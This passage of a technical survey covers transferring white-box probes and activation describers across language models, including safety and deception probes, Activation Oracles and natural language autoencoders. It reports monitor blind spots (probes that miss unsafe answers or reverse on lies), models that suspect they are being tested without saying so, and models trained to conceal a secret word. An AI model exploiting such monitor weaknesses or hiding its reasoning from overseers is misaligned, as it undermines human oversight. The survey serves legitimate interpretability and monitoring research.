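where aⱼ now stands for the anchor's activation. The right-hand side is a linear probe on the activation scaled to length 1, and its direction is a weighted sum of the anchors. When the probe moves to another model, the weights βⱼ stay fixed and that model's own anchor activations supply the new direction. Angles work in nearly the same way, because the arccosine is almost a straight line near 90 degrees. The direction can never leave the span of the anchors, so the probe can hardly detect a property that shows up only in directions perpendicular to all of them.

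### Fixed probes on language models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative representations enable portable white-box monitoring across language models*, used this method to move probes between language models. To avoid choosing which layers correspond across models, they joined the activations of all layers into one vector before measuring angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers of width 4,096, this vector has 131,072 entries. The cosine between two joined vectors is a weighted sum of the cosines at each layer, and the layers whose activations have the largest norms get the largest weights.

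They tested three kinds of property:

- **Trivia.** The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions), SciQ (science) and MMLU (general knowledge), with two or four options. Some probes predicted which option the model would choose. Others predicted which option was correct, which is a fact about the question rather than the model. The probes used 300 anchors and the last token of the prompt.
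- **Safety.** Each model answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The probes predicted this label from the answer's tokens, using 600 anchors.
- **Mathematics.** The models solved problems from a collection called MATH. After 128 tokens, the probes predicted whether the finished solution would be correct, using 300 anchors.

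The trivia and safety tests used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems, so the mathematics test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model in turn was the studied model, with the others as reference models. Bakker and Louizos froze each reference model's probe and applied it to the studied model's angles.

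The table gives AUROCs. Both native columns are for probes trained on the studied model with labels, the first on raw activations from one layer and the second on angles. "Borrowed, average" is the mean over all the reference models' probes. For "borrowed, selected", Bakker and Louizos tested each reference model's probe on the other reference models and used the one that did best.

| Property | Native, raw | Native, angles | Borrowed, average | Borrowed, selected |
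|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (2 options) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (4) | 0.855 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.769 |
| Correct option, MMLU (2) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, MMLU (4) | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.943 |
| Correct option, SciQ (2) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Correct option, SciQ (4) | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
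| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Replacing thousands of coordinates with a few hundred angles reduced native probes' performance only slightly, and improved it in mathematics. The selected borrowed probes kept 91 per cent of the native probes' above-chance AUROC for correct options, 85 per cent for safety, 88 per cent for mathematics and 99 per cent for the option the model would choose. Selection needs no labels from the studied model, but it needs labelled data from several reference models, so it takes more work than using a single trusted reference.

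Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of width 4,096, so Bakker and Louizos could also move raw probes between them unchanged. These raw probes averaged 0.480 on trivia, where borrowed probes that read angles averaged 0.940, and 0.497 on safety. Individual trivia results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, so a raw probe that seems to work on one new model may do so only by chance. Borrowed safety probes did only slightly better when they came from a model in the same family, averaging 0.849 rather than 0.808.

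Borrowed probes were also robust to some changes in the inputs. Probes trained on MATH and applied to another model's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, scored 0.705. Raw probes moved from MATH to GSM8K within the same model scored 0.630. When the trivia prompt was cut to a minimum, the scores of raw native probes for the correct option fell by 0.111 on average, while those of selected borrowed probes changed by about 0.011. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that native probes rely partly on features specific to one model and one prompt style.

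### Present but missed

Some borrowed probes failed completely, which the averages do not show. On two-option TruthfulQA, all five borrowed probes were near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, with a mean AUROC of 0.464, although its native probe worked well. That model was also the least accurate of the six on this test, choosing the correct option only 55.8 per cent of the time. Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia test, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the AUROC of the probes borrowed for it was 0.976.

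Bakker and Louizos found the same pattern when they compared three sizes of Llama on a larger set of MMLU questions. A probe from the 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's native probe. A probe from the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.505 on the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.682 for the smaller model's native probe.

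One possible explanation is that these probes mostly learn which option the model is about to choose. In an accurate model this is nearly always the correct option, so the training data can't separate the two. In a model that is right 56 per cent of the time, the chosen and correct options often differ. This conjecture fits the finding that probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly.

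The borrowed probe failed most clearly in mathematics. On GPT-OSS-20B, which was not among the reference models, its AUROC was 0.524, compared with 0.787 for the native probe. The native probe used the same kind of angles, so the angles did contain the information. The borrowed probe's weights were wrong for this model, because the pattern of angles that accompanied correct solutions in the reference models did not accompany them in GPT-OSS. A badly set threshold or a constant offset in the angles can't explain the failure, because neither affects AUROC.

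GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, but Bakker and Louizos cannot tell whether this caused the failure. It also ran with its reasoning mode on, so its first 128 tokens may have been a different kind of text from the other models' solutions. Borrowed probes did work on GPT-OSS for trivia, where they averaged 0.944 for the correct option.

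Borrowed safety probes also had mixed results on newer models.

| Studied model | BeaverTails: native | BeaverTails: borrowed | Toxic-chat: native | Toxic-chat: borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these models rarely gave unsafe answers. Three of GPT-OSS's 200 test answers (1.5 per cent) were unsafe, and one of OLMo's three test sets contained no unsafe answers. Rarity does not fully explain the lower scores, because the borrowed probe still scored 0.143 below the native one on Gemma's Toxic-chat answers, nearly 12 per cent of which were unsafe.

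Transfer can also work in only one direction. On BeaverTails, Llama-3.1-8B's probe reached 0.829 on Mistral-7B, but Mistral's probe scored 0.429 on Llama. Mistral was the worst source of safety probes overall, although probes from other models worked as well on it as on any other model.

The losses are larger at the low false-positive rates that matter for monitoring. When Bakker and Louizos set each probe to flag 10 per cent of safe answers, the native probes on angles caught 82 per cent of unsafe answers on BeaverTails and 66 per cent on Toxic-chat, while the selected borrowed probes caught 64 and 53 per cent. On BeaverTails, the borrowed probes' AUROC was 0.085 lower, and they missed twice as many unsafe answers, 36 per cent instead of 18. Most operators would accept only a false-positive rate far below 10 per cent.

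In all these cases a linear probe could find the property in the studied model, but the borrowed probe's boundary was in the wrong place. A user without labels from the studied model would have had no sign of this error.

### How much the anchors matter

On most trivia tests, AUROC for the correct option varied by only about 0.01 as the number of anchors ranged from 100 to 400. On two-option TruthfulQA, 100 anchors did slightly better than 400, at 0.759 compared with 0.727.

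Coverage matters more, at least in some cases. When the model and the dataset both changed, selected safety probes scored 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails but only 0.651 in the opposite direction. The BeaverTails anchors were also a slightly worse match for the Toxic-chat inputs, with the nearest anchor 69.3 degrees away on average, compared with 67.7 in the easier direction. The difference is small, and across all the tests this distance was only moderately related to the loss.

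Bakker and Louizos then drew half the anchors from each dataset, which needs no labels. They did this in a variant of the method that averages each anchor's activation over the model's own answer to the anchor prompt. For the average borrowed probe, the gap between the two directions shrank from 0.096 to 0.019, mainly because the easier direction got worse. For selected probes, the average AUROC over both directions fell from 0.750 to 0.704. However, at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, selected probes detected 36 per cent of unsafe answers in the hard direction, up from 25 per cent.

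This variant also shows that the anchors need not be the same text in every model. Each model writes a different answer to the same prompt, yet the AUROC of selected probes changed by at most 0.027 when the dataset stayed the same.

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether anchors could be matched between two models without knowing which anchor was which. They shuffled the studied model's 600 anchors and gave a matching program only the distances between anchors within each model. The program first paired anchors with similar distributions of distances, then adjusted the pairing until the two tables of distances agreed as well as possible. It matched 20.7 per cent of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16 per cent for random pairings. The two models therefore arrange the same examples in partly similar ways, even though they share no coordinate system.

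A borrowed safety probe reached an average AUROC of 0.790 with the recovered pairing, 0.832 with the true one and 0.548 with random ones. Most of the recovered pairs were wrong, so the probe's success suggests that the program often confused anchors with similar meanings, which would do little harm. Results again varied widely. On Toxic-chat, the program correctly matched 46.8 per cent of anchors between models of the same family, but only 5.3 per cent between models from different families. Between different families, the AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.846 with the true pairing.

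### Anchored probes after model updates

Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's update benchmark. They trained XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models to refuse unsafe requests, using LoRA or QLoRA and either 256 or 512 examples. Raw single-layer probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 in AUROC, while an anchored probe on six joined layers lost 0.001 to 0.042. With quantisation alone, the anchored probe lost at most 0.004.

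Much of this robustness may come from joining layers rather than from using anchors. Anchored probes at single layers did better than raw ones on the 3B model, but worse on the 7B model after all four updates, with losses of up to 0.130. A raw probe on the same six joined layers would be the natural comparison.

Invariance to rotation can't explain the result either. The main test measured the updated model's activations against the original model's anchor activations, so any rotation of the space would have changed the angles. Recomputing the anchors in the updated model, which would cancel a rotation, helped in some cases and hurt in others. The loss also looks larger when measured by separation, because the joined-layer probe's worst fall, from 0.993 to 0.951, reduces d by about a third under the bell-curve formula given earlier.

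### A deception probe across three families

Most safety probes in these tests concern harmful content. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) applied relative representations to lying. It used three models from different families, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once when asked plainly and once under a role-play instruction to give a false answer. Nyoma took activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through each model, described them by their cosine similarity to 48 neutral prompts, and standardised the similarities separately for each model.

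Probes trained on one model family and applied to another reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. But the role-play prompts were much longer than the plain questions, so the probes might have detected length. To check this, Nyoma padded the plain questions with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed high, at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer to and from Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and the Qwen probe's AUROC on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0.

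The reversed probe would have flagged the honest answers and passed the lies if used as a monitor. Nyoma found that the padding changed Phi-3's activations far more than the other models', and could not tell whether length had caused the original result or the padding had invalidated the test. The evidence for transfer that remains after controlling for length therefore comes from one pair of small models.

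A second confound is that the prompts instruct the model to lie, so a probe could detect the instruction rather than the deception. Nyoma partly addressed this by training probes on the role-play format and testing them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. When the format and the family both changed, the mean AUROC was 0.821, which rules out a probe that only recognises the wording of one template. But the bluffing prompts also instruct the model to make the user believe something false, so both formats share the instruction to deceive. The experiment did not include any unprompted lies.

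### Writing a probe as a sum of examples

A linear probe on cosines with the anchors amounts to a weighted sum of those anchors, usually several hundred of them. In *Probing by Analogy*, Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite the direction of an ordinary linear probe as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, while keeping its performance on the task. Ten examples are few enough for a person to read. A user can also move the probe to another model by running the same examples through that model and adding up the new activations with the same weights.

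Leask and Al Moubayed describe these probes as invariant to affine transformations, which are linear maps with an offset. Simple algebra shows what this requires. Let the direction be w = Σ αᵢ hᵢ, and let the second model's activations be h′ = M h + b, where M is invertible. The same recipe then gives

Σ αᵢ h′ᵢ = M w + b Σ αᵢ

If the weights αᵢ sum to zero, the offset disappears and the new direction is M w. This rule is correct for moving a steering vector but not a probe, so the scores change if M stretches the space.

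Correcting for each model's own covariance solves this. Let C be the covariance of the first model's activations, so that the second model's is C′ = M C Mᵀ. With both sets of activations centred,

(M w)ᵀ C′⁻¹ h′ = wᵀ C⁻¹ h

and every input keeps its score. The same correction would protect the angles to anchors from uneven stretching. Its drawback is that inverting C takes a lot of data, as it does for a least-squares map.

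The difference between two class averages is one such sum, with positive weights on one class and negative weights on the other. Anthropic's detector for sleeper agents, which had to be recomputed for each base model, was a smaller sum of just two activations, with weights of 1 and −1.

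## Reference spaces that answer in words

A fixed probe detects one property, and training it requires labelled examples. Some spaces are already tied to language, so a user who maps activations into one of them can describe a concept in words instead of training a probe, or can get a description without choosing a concept first. The closest such space is the last layer of the studied model itself, where the readout turns activations into token scores. Another is the space of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in full sentences. All of these methods save a lot of labelling, but they return plausible words for almost any vector, including one that the mapping has distorted.

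### The model's own vocabulary

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the readout U, whose rows act as linear probes for the next token, and applies it to earlier layers. At layer ℓ it computes

U h_ℓ

after the normalisation step that normally precedes the readout, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In effect it moves tens of thousands of fixed probes, unchanged, from the last layer to an earlier one.

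The logit lens works to some extent because the last activation is h_ℓ plus whatever the later layers add. The lens treats those additions as zero. Suppose the readout has the row (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "the", and the later layers usually subtract 4 from the second coordinate. A mid-layer activation of (2, 3) then gives "the" the higher score, although the last activation will be near (2, −1) and the model will predict "Paris".

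The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a map for each layer before applying the readout:

U (M_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

In the example, an offset of (0, −4) is enough. Training a language model does not require its earlier activations to suit the readout, and *LLM Microscope* (2025) explains that the map corrects the mismatch in both size and direction. Fitting the map minimises the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the lens's, so it needs no labels.

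This objective rewards a lens for predicting the output, not for showing what the layer represents. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might represent "Texas" halfway through and "Austin" at the end. A tuned lens that reads "Austin" from the middle layer scores better in training than one that reads "Texas". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns of this problem and cites work by Gurnee and colleagues in which the tuned lens skipped intermediate steps more than the logit lens did. The tuned lens is therefore a poor choice for finding what the output does not show.

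The map can also add words that don't come from the layer. If a layer held no information about the next token, the best possible lens would return the model's average output, in which common words have the highest probabilities. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that common tokens dominate the tuned lens's top predictions at early layers. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominate the logit lens's predictions, which the researchers attribute to the logit lens's inability to decode early layers. They treat bias from the tuned lens's training as a separate possibility that needs its own test.

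*What do your logits know?* (2026) measures how well tuned lenses perform on 16.4 million tokens of held-out text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) checks whether the choice of lens affects a study's conclusions. Replacing the logit lens with a tuned one made little difference on 100 yes-or-no questions, but the researchers call this result exploratory because they trained each lens only once and tested few layers.

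*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens to judge, at each step of a written solution, whether the model already favours the correct answer. Its verdicts matched a tuned lens's at least 99.2 per cent of the time, although the tuned lens was trained on only 30 examples and may have changed little from its starting point. They matched those of Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a new prompt and lets the model continue, on only about 75 per cent of 8,864 steps. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the correct answer. The researchers conclude that the logit lens misses information, but Patchscopes also runs the activation through more layers, which might compute an answer that the activation did not yet contain.

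Even an accurate lens gives a limited view. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model uses later may never appear as a top token. Both lenses also describe an activation only through single tokens, which can express "Paris" more easily than "the user is probably lying about their age".

### Text-to-Concept

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Its training places each picture's vector close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. A written phrase can therefore serve as a probe on CLIP's image vectors. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, extended this to image models that had never been trained on text. The method has four steps:

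1. Run pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, through the studied model and through CLIP's image encoder. Each picture x gives a pair of vectors, f(x) and c(x).
2. Fit a linear aligner by minimising the average of |M f(x) + b − c(x)|² over the pictures. This step does not use the category labels.
3. Put the name of a concept into templates such as "a photo of the large {}", encode each phrase with CLIP's text encoder, and average the results into a concept vector t.
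4. For a new picture, compute the cosine similarity between M f(x) + b and t. To classify the picture, choose the class with the most similar concept vector.

The third step replaces training a probe. When all concept vectors t have the same length, the ranking of concepts for a picture depends only on t · (M f(x) + b). This is an ordinary mapped reading with t as the probe, so a good result shows that the studied model's own features contain the information.

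The studied models each had about 25 million parameters, compared with 80 million for the CLIP encoder, and trained on about 0.3 per cent as many pictures. They still did well at zero-shot classification, which means sorting pictures into classes without labelled examples of those classes. Vision transformers trained without labels sorted pictures into 17 groups of living things, such as turtles and lizards, with 85 per cent accuracy. In a few tests, aligned models beat the CLIP model that supplied the concept vectors.

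Digits were much harder, and most models did only slightly better than chance. A ResNet trained to withstand adversarial attacks was about twice as accurate as the others on handwritten digits, but still far below CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that models trained on ImageNet don't learn to represent digits because the task doesn't require it. But the aligner, fitted on photographs of objects, may have lost the relevant directions, or CLIP's text vectors for digits may be poor. A native probe trained on labelled digits would show whether the models' features contained the information.

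The results for colour depend on the test. Most models beat CLIP at naming plain colours, but that test used only eleven pictures, each showing a different single colour. Moayeri and colleagues scored a ResNet-50 on 28 attributes in photographs. The overall AUROC was 0.8, and 72 per cent of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Parts of objects and animals were the most reliable, with nearly perfect scores, and colours were the least reliable.

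Moayeri and colleagues also trained an aligner directly to sort ImageNet pictures into their categories, using CLIP's text vectors for the category names. Compared with training it to match CLIP's image vectors, this raised accuracy by about 5 points on tasks related to ImageNet and lowered it by about 11 points on unrelated ones. Nothing in this training required the aligner to preserve information that didn't help with the training categories.

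### Concepts that CLIP lacks or confuses

A user can type any phrase, but CLIP's text encoder may not turn it into the right direction. Moayeri and colleagues found that the encoder often ignores negation and weights the words in a long phrase unevenly. The vector for "a cat that is not indoors" may therefore point towards indoor cats.

To remedy this, they encoded each concept separately and combined the results with ordinary logic. To find orange cats outdoors, they searched for pictures whose similarity to "cat" was at least three standard deviations above average, whose similarity to "orange" was at least two above, and whose similarity to "indoors" was below average. This handles "not" and "and" outside CLIP, but each concept still needs a good vector of its own.

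Errors are harder to notice when the method runs in reverse, turning vectors into words. Moayeri and colleagues took an image classifier's weight vector for each ImageNet category and mapped it into CLIP's space. They then gave the mapped vector to ZeroCap, a program that uses a CLIP vector to guide the language model GPT-2. ZeroCap produced one word for each vector, and paid workers compared the word with pictures from the category. The table shows how often the workers accepted the word under three increasingly lenient standards.

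| Classifier | Names the main object | Names that or a similar object | Names anything common in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 70% | 85% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 71% | 88% | 95% |
| DINO vision transformer | 60% | 76% | 92% |

Some of the failures were bizarre. Depending on the classifier, the program returned "3", "glucose" or "neuron" for "ballpoint pen", and "small", "Pluto" or "world" for "front curtain". The aligner may be part of the cause. It was fitted to map activations, but a category's weight vector is a probe, and probes need a different mapping if the aligner stretches the space. Moayeri and colleagues also had to rescale the weight vectors to match the activations, which improved the results drastically. The program always returned a word, and only someone who already knew the category could tell that "glucose" was wrong.

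### Translating only what drives a decision

Text-to-Concept compares text with all of a picture's features, so the best-matching phrase may describe something prominent that had no influence on the classifier's answer. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, give the example of a picture that a classifier labels "cat" and Text-to-Concept describes as "cushions". Their own method, TEXTER, selects the features that matter for the decision before translating them:

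1. It scores each feature's contribution to the predicted class with integrated gradients. This technique multiplies the feature's value by the average slope of the class score as all the features rise from zero to their actual values. If the class score is a weighted sum of the features, the contribution is simply the feature's value times its weight.
2. It keeps the six features with the highest scores and generates an artificial picture that activates them strongly.
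3. It runs this picture through the classifier and the same kind of aligner as before, then picks the three candidate phrases closest to the result.

In the cat example, TEXTER's description is "whisker spots".

To check whether the artificial pictures preserve what led to the original prediction, Yamauchi and colleagues had the classifier label them. ResNet-50 gave the original label 92 per cent of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11 per cent. Using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the transformer's own neurons raised the transformer's figure to 99 per cent. The same change lowered the figures for the convolutional networks, in one case from 79 to 48 per cent.

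The evidence for the descriptions is weaker. On 100 photographs, the CLIP similarity between ResNet-50's artificial pictures and the chosen phrases averaged 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for Text-to-Concept and 0.205 for phrases picked at random. The comparison favours TEXTER because TEXTER generated the artificial pictures used as the standard. The phrases also come from a narrow list. For each predicted class, a language model wrote 100 candidates from the class name, and a vision-language model wrote 30 more from the name and the picture. Even a random choice from such a list sounds sensible, and the output will still be three plausible reasons when the classifier relies on something no candidate mentions.

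### Language models trained to answer questions about activations

A language model can describe an activation without a list of candidates. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer questions about the original model's activations. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the training data, which consisted of instructions (such as to talk like a pirate), user messages, replies that followed the instructions, and questions and answers about how the assistant would behave. The original model processed the text, and the researchers inserted its activations from layer 15 into the copy's input layer, followed by a question. The 16,732 examples covered goals, personas and facts given in the prompt.

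Pan and colleagues sometimes gave the copy only the activations for the later text, to keep it from just learning to read off the instruction's words. These activations still carry traces of the instruction, because a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The training answers follow from the instruction, but nobody checked that the activations represented them, so the 2026 version of *LatentQA* calls the answers pseudo-labels.

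Pan and colleagues scored the copy on questions with known answers. It was on average 32 percentage points more accurate than linear probes on facts about a named subject, such as which sport LeBron James plays. In another test, it answered questions about a hidden persona from the activations for the user's message alone. It scored 11 points higher than GPT-4, which was given the text of both the message and the reply.

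In one example, the hidden persona was the mathematician Claude Shannon, but the reply mentioned only a codebreaker, which would also fit Alan Turing. When asked for the persona's most famous discovery, the copy named information theory. Unless this was a lucky guess, the activations must have distinguished Shannon from Turing. They need not have contained anything about information theory, because the copy is a language model and can supply that fact from its own training. It can also supply the sport LeBron James plays. A linear probe can't supply such facts, which partly explains its lower score.

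Anthropic extended this approach in 2025 with Activation Oracles, which are trained on three kinds of data. The first is the LatentQA dataset. The second is a set of seven classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive. In the third, the oracle predicts the text just before or after the token whose activation it receives. This task needs no labels, so it can use large amounts of varied text.

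Anthropic scored the oracles on four auditing tasks, each using a model fine-tuned to have some hidden knowledge or behaviour. In one, the model gives hints about a secret word but never states it, and the oracle has to name the word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four. They had trained only on the original models' activations, so these results also show that a fixed describer can work on a fine-tuned copy without a map.

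Anthropic warns that an oracle may draw conclusions that the studied model has not. For example, the model might encode several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, while the oracle combines those facts and outputs "Irish". This would correctly describe the user but misreport what the model had inferred. A linear probe can also combine separate clues, but only by adding them.

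### Describing an activation without a question

Both methods need training questions with supplied answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method without this requirement. It uses two language models, both built from the studied model. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short text, and the reconstructor produces a vector from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation. R² measures how well this works, as it does for a fitted map.

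This objective doesn't require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two models had probably not developed a private code.

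Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scored the descriptions on five tasks with known answers. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the describer for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would do well on all five tasks, so the tasks measure progress in training more than usefulness.

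*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead tests for knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

A harder task is to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said so. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent (two of 50 transcripts), and both transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and steering the model towards or away from the suspicion moved the rate in the expected direction.

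*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts these results as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. This is a weaker claim than saying the descriptions characterise that state correctly, and the details in the descriptions are often false. Given a text about Korean historical records, the describer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and that training did not reduce the rate of false statements.

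Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well such descriptions separate true accounts from false ones. The test scored each account by how close the reconstructor's output was to the real activation, and treated the verbaliser's own description as the true account. That description scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When it was compared with equally fluent edits of itself that contained one false claim about the conversation, it scored higher only 60.2 per cent of the time across 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is not clearly better than chance.

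The result follows from the training objective, which rewards text that rebuilds the activation well overall. One wrong detail barely changes the reconstruction, so training hardly penalises the verbaliser for it. The supposedly true accounts may have contained false details of their own, which weakens the test. But the test covered only claims that anyone could check against the conversation, and claims about the model's reasoning should be harder to judge.

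Verbalisers, like oracles, can work on fine-tuned copies. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers unchanged to twelve copies trained to hint at a secret word, and the descriptions stated the word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. However, a verbaliser that picked up the hints could have guessed the word from them. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between the copy's activation and the original model's, which should exclude much of what both models take from the text. The descriptions still revealed the word for most copies.

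### Explaining Qwen's features with Gemma's describer

A new base model normally needs its own verbaliser, which takes far more compute to train than a probe. A linear map might let the new model reuse an existing one. An informal experiment published online in 2026 tested this with the public verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it, using 45 directions from a sparse autoencoder for Qwen's layer 20. Lin and Chanin had already reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that a verbaliser can explain such a direction even though it was trained on whole activations.

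The experimenter fitted a ridge map from Qwen's layer 20 to Gemma's layer 41, using 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with a fifth set aside for testing. Each activation was the average over a sentence's tokens. On the test sentences, the mapped activations had a cosine similarity of 0.868 with Gemma's real ones. This figure may overstate the map's accuracy, because activations often share a large common component, and a map that always returned Gemma's average activation might also score well. R² would have measured how much the map predicted beyond that average.

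The small number of sentences also limits the map. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and a ridge map responds only to directions that occur in the fitting data. With 800 sentences, it sends at least 2,784 independent directions to zero. Any part of a feature that lies in those directions never reaches Gemma's verbaliser.

Qwen's verbaliser explained the 45 original directions, and Gemma's explained the mapped ones. For each feature, the experimenter used a small text-embedding model to measure the similarity between the two explanations, then subtracted the average similarity between Gemma's explanation of that feature and Qwen's explanations of the others. This removes the similarity that comes from the verbalisers' shared writing style.

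| Input to Gemma's verbaliser | Average gain in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped direction | 0.163 | 0.118 to 0.207 |
| Mapped direction mixed with an average Gemma activation | 0.209 | 0.161 to 0.257 |

Mixing in an average activation made the input more like the verbaliser's training inputs. Without it, the explanations often included the claim that the last token was "e.g.", which must have come from the verbaliser and not from the feature. A Procrustes map gave clearly lower similarities than the ridge map.

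The gains show that the transfer usually preserved a feature's general topic, but it could lose its exact scope. Qwen's verbaliser explained one feature as food preparation, and the feature's published label was "food and recipes". After the map, Gemma's verbaliser explained it as the preparation of mushrooms. That explanation was fluent and specific, and a user without the label or Qwen's explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

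A fixed probe is less sensitive to this kind of error because errors perpendicular to its weight vector don't change its output. A verbaliser uses the whole vector, so an error in any direction can change its description, and the changed description reads as well as the correct one.

The error doesn't show up in the similarity score either. Cooking mushrooms is much closer to food preparation than to some of the other topics, such as war, music and religion, so a feature like this one can raise the average gain. Denamganaï's test had the same pattern, since its results were perfect against unrelated accounts but poor against accounts that differed in a detail.

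The map may not have introduced the mushrooms, since verbalisers often produce the right theme with made-up details even when applied to the model they were trained on. Running Gemma's verbaliser on Gemma's own direction for food preparation would help distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment did not include this control.

The experiment was also very small. It used one pair of models, one pair of layers at similar relative depth, and 45 features from deliberately varied topics. Its inputs were all feature directions, so it did not test whether Gemma's verbaliser can describe what Qwen represents while processing a real text. Monitoring would often require finer distinctions than the one between cooking and war. For example, it might need to distinguish lying from writing dialogue for a liar, which are about as closely related as mushrooms and food.

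## What similarity scores say about whether a reading will carry over

A similarity score reduces the activations of two models on the same inputs to one number. Computing it requires no labels, so a user could do it before moving a probe from one model to the other. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) cites a review that lists more than thirty such scores. Researchers have mostly used them to ask whether separately trained models come to represent the world in the same way. Whether a high score also means that a particular reading will transfer depends on what the score measures.

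### Three common scores

Let the matrix X hold one model's activations for n inputs, one row per input, and let Y hold the other model's, both after subtracting the averages. The table K_X = X Xᵀ lists the dot products between the activations of every pair of inputs, and K_Y does the same for the second model. Both tables are n by n, whatever the models' widths. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) treats the tables as two long lists and takes the cosine between them:

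CKA = Σ K_X(i, j) K_Y(i, j) / (|K_X| |K_Y|)

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling either model's activations doesn't change it, but uneven stretching does. High-variance directions dominate the score because a direction's weight grows with the square of its variance.

The Procrustes distance is the error that remains after the best rotation or reflection R, the same R that can serve as a fitted map:

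P = min |X − Y R|

If one model is narrower, researchers pad its activations with columns of zeros. They often scale both sets of activations to a total squared length of 1, so that P runs from 0 for a perfect match to √2 (about 1.41). The scaled distance is unaffected by the same changes as CKA, but it weights each direction only in proportion to its variance.

Mutual nearest neighbours looks only at which inputs lie close together. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs whose activations are nearest to that of input i, the score is

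(1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

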